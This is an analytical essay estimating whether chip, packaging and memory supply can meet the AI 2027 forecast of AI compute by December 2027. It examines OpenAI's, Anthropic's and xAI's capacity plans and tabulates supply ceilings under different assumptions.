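OpenAI's plan is therefore about as ambitious as the forecast, but it is only a plan, and it comes from a memo meant to persuade investors that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had by then identified just over 8 GW, so it had apparently not yet found all 12 GW.

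OpenAI has since signed more contracts, including an August lease of a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). A site that large is unlikely to be fully running by December 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects are behind schedule. A 30-megawatt site has room for about 9,000 Rubins, so OpenAI would need more than 200 such sites to house 2 million Rubins.

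Anthropic may be growing faster than OpenAI expected. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic at 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. In an October article in *AI* based on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) gave 5 GW for 2026 and 9.5 GW for 2027. If Anthropic's new chips were as efficient as OpenAI's, 9.5 GW would equal 11 to 14 million H100e, but many of Anthropic's chips are Trainium2s, which are less efficient than Blackwells.

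Musk's target for xAI is 10 GW by 2027, seven times its earlier capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. If xAI added all of that with Rubins, it would need about 2.6 million. With 2 million for OpenAI and 1.4 million for Anthropic, the total is 6 million, or 60 percent of the world's packages in the reference case. Some of this is double counting, because Anthropic rents capacity from Musk's company, but the three plans would still leave few chips for Google, Meta, China and everyone else. Any one of these companies could plausibly get the forecast's share, but all three reaching their targets is much less likely.

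### Renting instead of owning

A developer doesn't need its own contracts for wafers, packaging and memory. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. These companies buy from Nvidia, which reserves capacity at TSMC and orders the HBM. *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia and SK Hynix's parent group agreed in July 2026 on a long-term supply of HBM4 for Rubin. Google and Amazon hold similar allocations for the TPUs and Trainium chips that Anthropic rents.

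If the leading developer rented only Nvidia chips, it would need 175,000 of the 1.2 million CoWoS wafers that analysts expect Nvidia to use in 2027, or 15 percent. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 already equalled about 13 percent of all the computing power Nvidia had sold, so 15 percent would be a small increase for OpenAI.

A developer can get enough compute more easily if it uses several kinds of chips. Anthropic has software that distributes its work among Trainiums, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so it needs a smaller part of each designer's supply and can switch when one of them runs short. InterCapital, an investment site, lists a deal for about 3.5 GW of TPUs from 2027 through 2031. At the efficiency of Google's existing TPUs, that is about 3.5 million H100e, spread over five years.

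However, these suppliers are also Anthropic's competitors. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". Contracts reduce this risk but don't remove it. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). This gives the suppliers a reason to deliver on time, but a delay would still leave Anthropic with fewer chips for training models.

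Dean expected the leader to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to own about 6 million H100e, or 6 percent of the world's stock, by the end of 2027. That now looks unlikely for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). At Dean's 2026 cost of $20,000 per H100e, $482 million would buy about 24,000 H100e. Anthropic has since started a programme to run data centres outside the big cloud providers, but it will lease those too. The error affects who owns the chips but hardly changes how many the leader can use.

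### Paying for a fifth of production

A developer must outbid other users to raise its share, and the leading developers have been able to do so. Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing power. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of a 30 percent rise in AI chip rental prices in early 2026.

Higher prices mean that the leader gets less for its money than Dean assumed. In the forecast, the leader spends $30 billion in 2026 to use an average of 4 million H100e. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion that year. Long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in 2025, and newer ones cost up to 30 percent more. At those prices, $50 billion pays for an average of 3 to 4 million H100e. OpenAI has also raised its long-term spending plans, from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan,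 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

Binding commitments are smaller than the plans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, but only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026. At the same prices, $70.7 billion rents an average of 4 to 6 million H100e over those months, while the leading developer in Dean's forecast averages about 8 million. Anthropic can still order more, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth so that it could still pay its bills if demand disappointed.

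Even if developers keep outbidding others, their share can't keep rising for long. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Two more years at those rates would multiply its share by (4 ÷ 3)², or about 1.8, and take it from 9 percent of the chips sold to about 15 percent, the bottom of Dean's range. After a few more years, a leader would run out of other users to displace and could grow only as fast as chip production.

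### OpenAI's chip deal and its letters of intent for memory

Some of OpenAI's best-known supply agreements were not orders. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced that OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, or about 3 million Rubins. Roytburg (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 2 December that the agreement was still a letter of intent.

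The memory agreements were even larger. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to increase production for its Stargate data centre programme, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". DIGITIMES reported that both manufacturers had confirmed the figure. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* cited an estimate that this volume could be 40 percent of the world's DRAM output, and Korean reports that much of it would be HBM.

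The target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month is far more than the forecast requires. At 29.5 HBM stacks per wafer, the leading developer's 17 million stacks a year take about 48,000 wafers a month, or 5 percent of the target, and the whole world needs 240,000 a month in the reference case. If all 900,000 wafers went into HBM, they would supply enough memory for nearly 40 million Rubins a year. Ordinary server memory would account for some of the difference between the target and the forecast, but hardly all of it.

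OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month was probably never meant for 2027. According to Contrary Research, the South Korean presidential adviser Kim Yong-beom said OpenAI was seeking that number in 2029. Contrary Research also cites estimates that in February 2026 Samsung could process about 680,000 DRAM wafers a month and SK Hynix 620,000. OpenAI's target would have taken 69 percent of their combined capacity, leaving little for Nvidia or for phones and computers.

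The letters also did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* points out, though DRAM prices rose sharply after the announcement. Jie likewise describes the 900,000 as a production target, not a binding order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026 and met executives from both companies. Both had already committed their HBM for 2027, and neither announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Most of the HBM that OpenAI uses in 2027 will probably be in chips that Nvidia has sold to cloud companies.

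## How much computing power the 2027 capacity plans could yield

We can also work in the other direction, from the wafers and memory that suppliers plan for 2027 to the computing power they could yield. For each of the three inputs, we take the supply that arrives in time for 2027 deliveries, subtract what other products will use, and convert the rest into packages. The smallest result is the year's maximum output.

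For logic, TSMC would supply 2.2 million N3 wafers if output stayed at the reported year-end rate, or about 2.6 million if it grew as fast as TSMC's guidance implies. Nobody publishes the share that goes to accelerators. SemiAnalysis expects AI-related chips of all kinds to take 86 percent of N3 output, so the table uses an assumed share of 35 to 60 percent for accelerators, with the rest going to server processors, network chips, phones and other products.

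For CoWoS, the low value assumes that new lines open only in the second half of 2027, and the high value uses the optimists' capacity forecast. Both exclude capacity for AMD's Venice processors and another tenth for other products. The high case assumes 14 Rubins per wafer instead of 16, because 14 was the better fit for Blackwell in 2025.

HBM needs no such deduction. The middle value of 4.6 billion GB is slightly below the centre of the supply range because the 2025 check supported the lower end. Each Rubin has 288 GB of HBM. Packaging yields are 90, 95 and 98 percent in the three columns.

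| 2027 deliveries | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 2.2 million | 2.4 million | 2.6 million |
| Share for accelerators | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Good dies per wafer after packaging | 27 | 40 | 50 |
| Packages that logic allows | 10.4 million | 24 million | 39 million |
| CoWoS wafers for accelerators | 1.2 million | 1.4 million | 1.6 million |
| Rubins per CoWoS wafer | 9 | 12 | 14 |
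| Packages that CoWoS allows | 9.7 million | 16.0 million | 22.0 million |
| HBM | 4.1 billion GB | 4.6 billion GB | 5.7 billion GB |
| Packages that HBM allows | 12.8 million | 15.2 million | 19.4 million |
| Scarcest input | CoWoS | HBM | HBM |
| Ceiling at 4 H100e per Rubin (16-bit) | 39 million H100e | 61 million H100e | 78 million H100e |
| Ceiling at 6 H100e (Dean's estimate) | 58 million H100e | 91 million H100e | 116 million H100e |
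| Ceiling at 8.8 H100e (8-bit) | 85 million H100e | 134 million H100e | 171 million H100e |

The middle HBM figure, for example, is

4.6 billion GB × 0.95 ÷ 288 GB = 15.2 million packages.

The forecast requires 60 million H100e in 2027. In 16-bit arithmetic, the middle case matches that almost exactly, while the low case is about a third short. At Dean's original 6 H100e per Rubin, only the low case falls short, by just 3 percent. In 8-bit arithmetic, all three cases are well above 60 million.

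The low and high columns are both unlikely, because each requires several unrelated factors to push the estimate in the same direction. The size of Rubin's interposer, for instance, has nothing to do with how much HBM Samsung can make. But the middle column is less certain than its match with the forecast suggests. At 16 bits, it has only 1 percent more HBM and 6 percent more CoWoS capacity than the forecast requires, and the uncertainty in both supplies is much larger than these margins.

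In the low case, CoWoS is the scarcest input, and logic is nearly as scarce. In the middle case, HBM is the scarcest, but CoWoS capacity would allow only 5 percent more packages than the HBM supply does, so extra memory would soon run into the packaging limit. Extra packaging from companies other than TSMC would not raise output in this case without more memory. Enverus, an energy analytics firm, names advanced packaging as the main near-term bottleneck, as in the low case. Memory seems the more likely bottleneck for 2027, because it overtook packaging as the scarcest input during 2025 and memory makers expect the shortage to last.

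These ceilings exclude chips from Chinese foundries. Huawei sold roughly half a million H100e in 2025, so even if its output grew several-fold, that would add only a few million H100e.

### What changes the answer

Each row below changes one assumption in the middle case, except the last, which combines two changes.

| Change to the middle case | Scarcest input | Packages | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits |
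|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | HBM | 15.2 million | 61 million | 134 million |
| Rubin fills a 5.5-reticle interposer | CoWoS | 12.0 million | 48 million | 105 million |
| Half of the Rubins have 192 GB | CoWoS | 16.0 million | 64 million | 140 million |
| A tenth of the packages have 1 terabyte | HBM | 12.2 million | 49 million | 107 million |
| 50% of logic dies work instead of 70% | HBM | 15.2 million | 61 million | 134 million |
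| Packaging yield is 90% | HBM | 14.4 million | 58 million | 127 million |
| Accelerators get 30% of N3 wafers | Logic | 14.4 million | 58 million | 127 million |
| A quarter of the packages are B300s | HBM | 15.2 million | 55 million | 110 million |
| 5.1 million of the packages are TPUs | CoWoS | 16.7 million | 58 million | 114 million |
| B300s are a quarter of Nvidia's packages, plus 5.1 million TPUs | HBM | 16.9 million | 54 million | 97 million |

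None of the physical changes moves the total by much more than a quarter, but switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles it. It therefore makes sense to define the H100e before considering yields when judging whether the forecast will come true.

Reducing the memory in half of the Rubins would add little computing power, because HBM supply would then allow 18 million packages but CoWoS lines could assemble only 16 million. Adding memory would lower computing power by more than reducing it would raise it, because HBM is already the limit.

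Logic yield makes no difference in the table because the middle case has so many spare wafers. Logic would become the scarcest input if accelerators' share of N3 fell below 32 percent at middle yields, or below 44 percent if only half the dies work. According to Chen, Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, so accelerators' share of N3 depends partly on how quickly Apple moves to N2.

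The table also shows that the total depends on the mix of chips. A B300 uses as much memory as a Rubin but provides less computing power, so shifting another 10% of the packages from Rubins to B300s lowers the total by about 2 million H100e at 16 bits and by nearly 10 million at 8 bits.

While memory is the limit, chips are best compared by H100e per gigabyte of HBM. A TPU v7 provides 2.3 H100e with 192 GB, or 1.2 H100e per 100 GB. A Rubin provides 1.4 per 100 GB at 16 bits, so giving memory to Google instead of Nvidia reduces total 16-bit computing power only slightly. At 8 bits, a Rubin provides 3.1 H100e per 100 GB, about 2.5 times as much as a TPU would with the same memory. Amazon's Trainium2 provides only 0.7 per 100 GB. If Amazon used a tenth of the HBM for chips like that, the 16-bit total would fall by 3 million H100e. The actual loss should be smaller, because Amazon is moving to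 a newer chip, Trainium3, which Epoch AI says was already in production in early 2026.

The last row is probably the most realistic. It uses the estimate of 5.1 million TPUs that I/O Fund cites and allows for a gradual change from Blackwell to Rubin. It gives 54 million H100e at 16 bits, 10 percent less than the forecast requires, and 97 million at 8 bits, about 60 percent more.

Extrapolating recent growth gives an estimate between those two. Dean's forecast needs production to grow 2.4-fold from 2026 to 2027. If it grows about 2.5-fold, the recent yearly rate in You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the 25 to 30 million H100e made in 2026 would become 63 to 75 million. Epoch AI measures H100e in 8-bit operations, and on that measure production would have to grow more than three-fold to reach 97 million. That is possible because Rubin improves on its predecessor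 in 8-bit arithmetic much more than Blackwell did, but it would break sharply from the trend.

Enverus is far more pessimistic. In its base case, AI chip production rises from about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. Dean budgeted 550 watts of data centre power for each H100e in 2027, so 60 million H100e would need 33 GW. If Enverus were right and counted power the same way, the forecast would be at least three years early. But a gigawatt of Blackwells provides about 1.2 million H100e, so the chips made in 2026 probably already need 21 to 25 GW. Enverus may be counting only the power the chips themselves draw, which is less than a data centre needs to run them. Otherwise, its 2030 figure is hard to reconcile with current production.

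### Objections to using capacity plans as evidence

Treating the year-end packaging rate as the rate for all of 2027 would overstate supply. At 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month, the year's total would be 2.4 million, 30 percent more than the 1.85 million available for that year's deliveries. After subtracting other products, that would be enough for 21 million Rubins instead of 16 million, and packaging would look plentiful when it is almost as scarce as memory. The tables above instead assume that capacity climbs steadily, and the low case allows for new lines opening late. The HBM supply estimate doesn't have this problem because it is based on yearly shipments.

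A harder problem is that many reports may repeat the same few sources, so ten articles that agree on 200,000 wafers a month may provide no more evidence than one. Epoch AI's CoWoS figures for the end of each year from 2023 to 2026 all draw on the industry site SemiWiki, and only the last two have a second source, either TrendForce or DigiTimes. Epoch AI also treats Goldman Sachs's $36 billion estimate of the 2025 HBM market as support for Micron's $35 billion, but it is support only if the bank did not start from Micron's number.

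Chip sales provide an independent check on past capacity, because every chip sold had to be packaged. If Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and packages per wafer are right, the four big designers used 87 percent of reported CoWoS capacity in 2025, so true capacity was at most 13 percent below the reported figure. Allowing for errors in its inputs, Epoch AI found almost no chance that the four designers needed more CoWoS than the reported supply in 2025, and about a 5 percent chance that the same was true of HBM.

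Some of the outside estimates also differ, which suggests that they weren't copied from one another. JP Morgan puts Broadcom's use of CoWoS wafers in 2025 at 96,000, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google's TPUs. Epoch AI suggests that JP Morgan may have included chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, such as Meta. For AMD, the two estimates are 52,000 and 55,000. This evidence can't confirm a target for December 2027, but it does suggest that the same kinds of reports have not badly overstated capacity in the past.

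Plans also change, and recent changes to CoWoS plans have been upward. Epoch AI's dataset still lists 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, whereas newer reports give about 130,000. Late deliveries of packaging equipment could reduce the planned capacity. If CoWoS stayed at 130,000 wafers a month through 2027, TSMC could package about 12.8 million Rubins for accelerator customers, or 51 million H100e at 16 bits.

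Plants and equipment have long lead times, so capacity next year is less likely to differ from plan than capacity in 2030. How much a delay matters depends on how a Rubin's computing power is measured. In the middle case of 15.2 million Rubins, output could fall by a third and still meet the forecast at 6 H100e per package, or by 55 percent at 8 bits, but it could hardly fall at all at 16 bits.

Another objection is that the shortage is evidence about demand, not volume. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that American AI companies can't get enough chips, and that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure. This is in line with Dean's forecast that the world will spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. But when memory prices rise severalfold, a bigger budget may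 buy the same number of chips.

This is a good objection to inferring production from order books. The tables here use the shortage only to justify assuming that factories will run at full capacity. If demand collapsed, the factories would produce less than the ceiling.

Some chips go unsold even in a shortage. The H20s and H200s that Nvidia wrote off or still held at the end of 2025 contained about 9 percent of the silicon it packaged that year. A similar loss in 2027 would lower the most realistic 16-bit total from 54 million H100e to about 51 million.

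Finally, chips that arrive late in 2027 may not be running by the end of December. In the middle case, about 18 million H100e at 16 bits would still be uninstalled at year-end if installation took three months, or about 6 million if it took one month. Dean's stock includes these chips, but the leading developer in the scenario needs chips it can use.

A finished chip also needs a building, cooling and a power connection. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports an International Energy Agency finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres. According to the article's headline, 93 large "AI factories" have a projected capacity of around 50 GW. At the 3.3 kilowatts that Dean expected each Rubin to need, the 15.2 million Rubins in the middle case would use 50 GW on their own, and the 10 million in the reference case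 would use 33 GW. Companies could therefore receive all the chips in the forecast and still have to leave some in storage.

### What the forecast's authors have said since

The AI Futures Project has been working on a new compute forecast, but what is known about its numbers comes mainly from another group. The project's original model, which extended beyond the scenario, had AI data centres reaching 435 GW by 2030. The June 2026 version of the Europe 2031 forecast projects slower growth, reaching about 370 GW in 2031, and describes this as in line with the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work. In the Europe 2031 projection, yearly growth slows from around 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031.

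An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 page put the revised figure at 300 GW by 2030, 31 percent below the original. The published page omits it, so the figure is best treated as a second-hand report of work in progress.

Cutting AI data centre capacity in 2030 from 435 GW to 300 GW implies a much smaller cut in 2027. Europe 2031 estimates that capacity was about 30 GW at the start of 2026. It would have to grow 1.71-fold a year to reach 435 GW by the end of 2030, or 1.58-fold a year to reach 300 GW. At the end of 2027, capacity on the slower path would be 14 percent lower than on the faster one.

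Even 14 percent may be too much. Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown to an expected shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on logic wafers, but that shortage would mostly affect later years. Most of the N3 lines that will supply chips for 2027 are already running, and accelerators need only a fraction of their wafers.

By 2031, EUV machines could well be the limit. Europe 2031 projects 370 GW of AI computing power that year and assumes about 700 EUV machines, enough to add 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards if they made only AI chips. Using half their time, they could add 390 to 430 GW, which is more than the projection needs. But Enverus estimates that AI used 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and will use only about 30 percent by 2030. At 30 percent, the same machines would add 234 to 261 GW. Including the 30 GW that already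 existed, the total in 2031 would be less than 300 GW, well short of the projection.

Forecasts in gigawatts also don't translate directly into H100e. Dean forecast that AI data centres would need 15 GW at the end of 2025, half of Europe 2031's figure for the same date, even though his estimate of computing power was only 10 percent too low. Either the chips need more power than he expected, or the two forecasts count different equipment. A lower forecast in gigawatts could therefore leave the number of H100e unchanged if chips became more efficient.

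The team's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 9 July 2026 and describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, so its main storyline doesn't replace the 2027 forecast. The draft of Europe 2031 said the new compute forecast would accompany a scenario called "AI 2030", which may have been an earlier name for this one. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) refers readers to the scenario's supplements for much of the team's current thinking.

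The other updates to AI 2027 are mainly about AI capabilities. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in February, they expected growth in training compute to slow. They thought this would delay the rise from automated coding to superintelligence to somewhere between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In November the team moved its dates earlier again, for reasons unrelated to chip supply. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest influence was a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. The team now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Faster research could bring the scenario's events forward without more chips, so the new dates are not evidence that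 the world will have 100 million H100e by December 2027.
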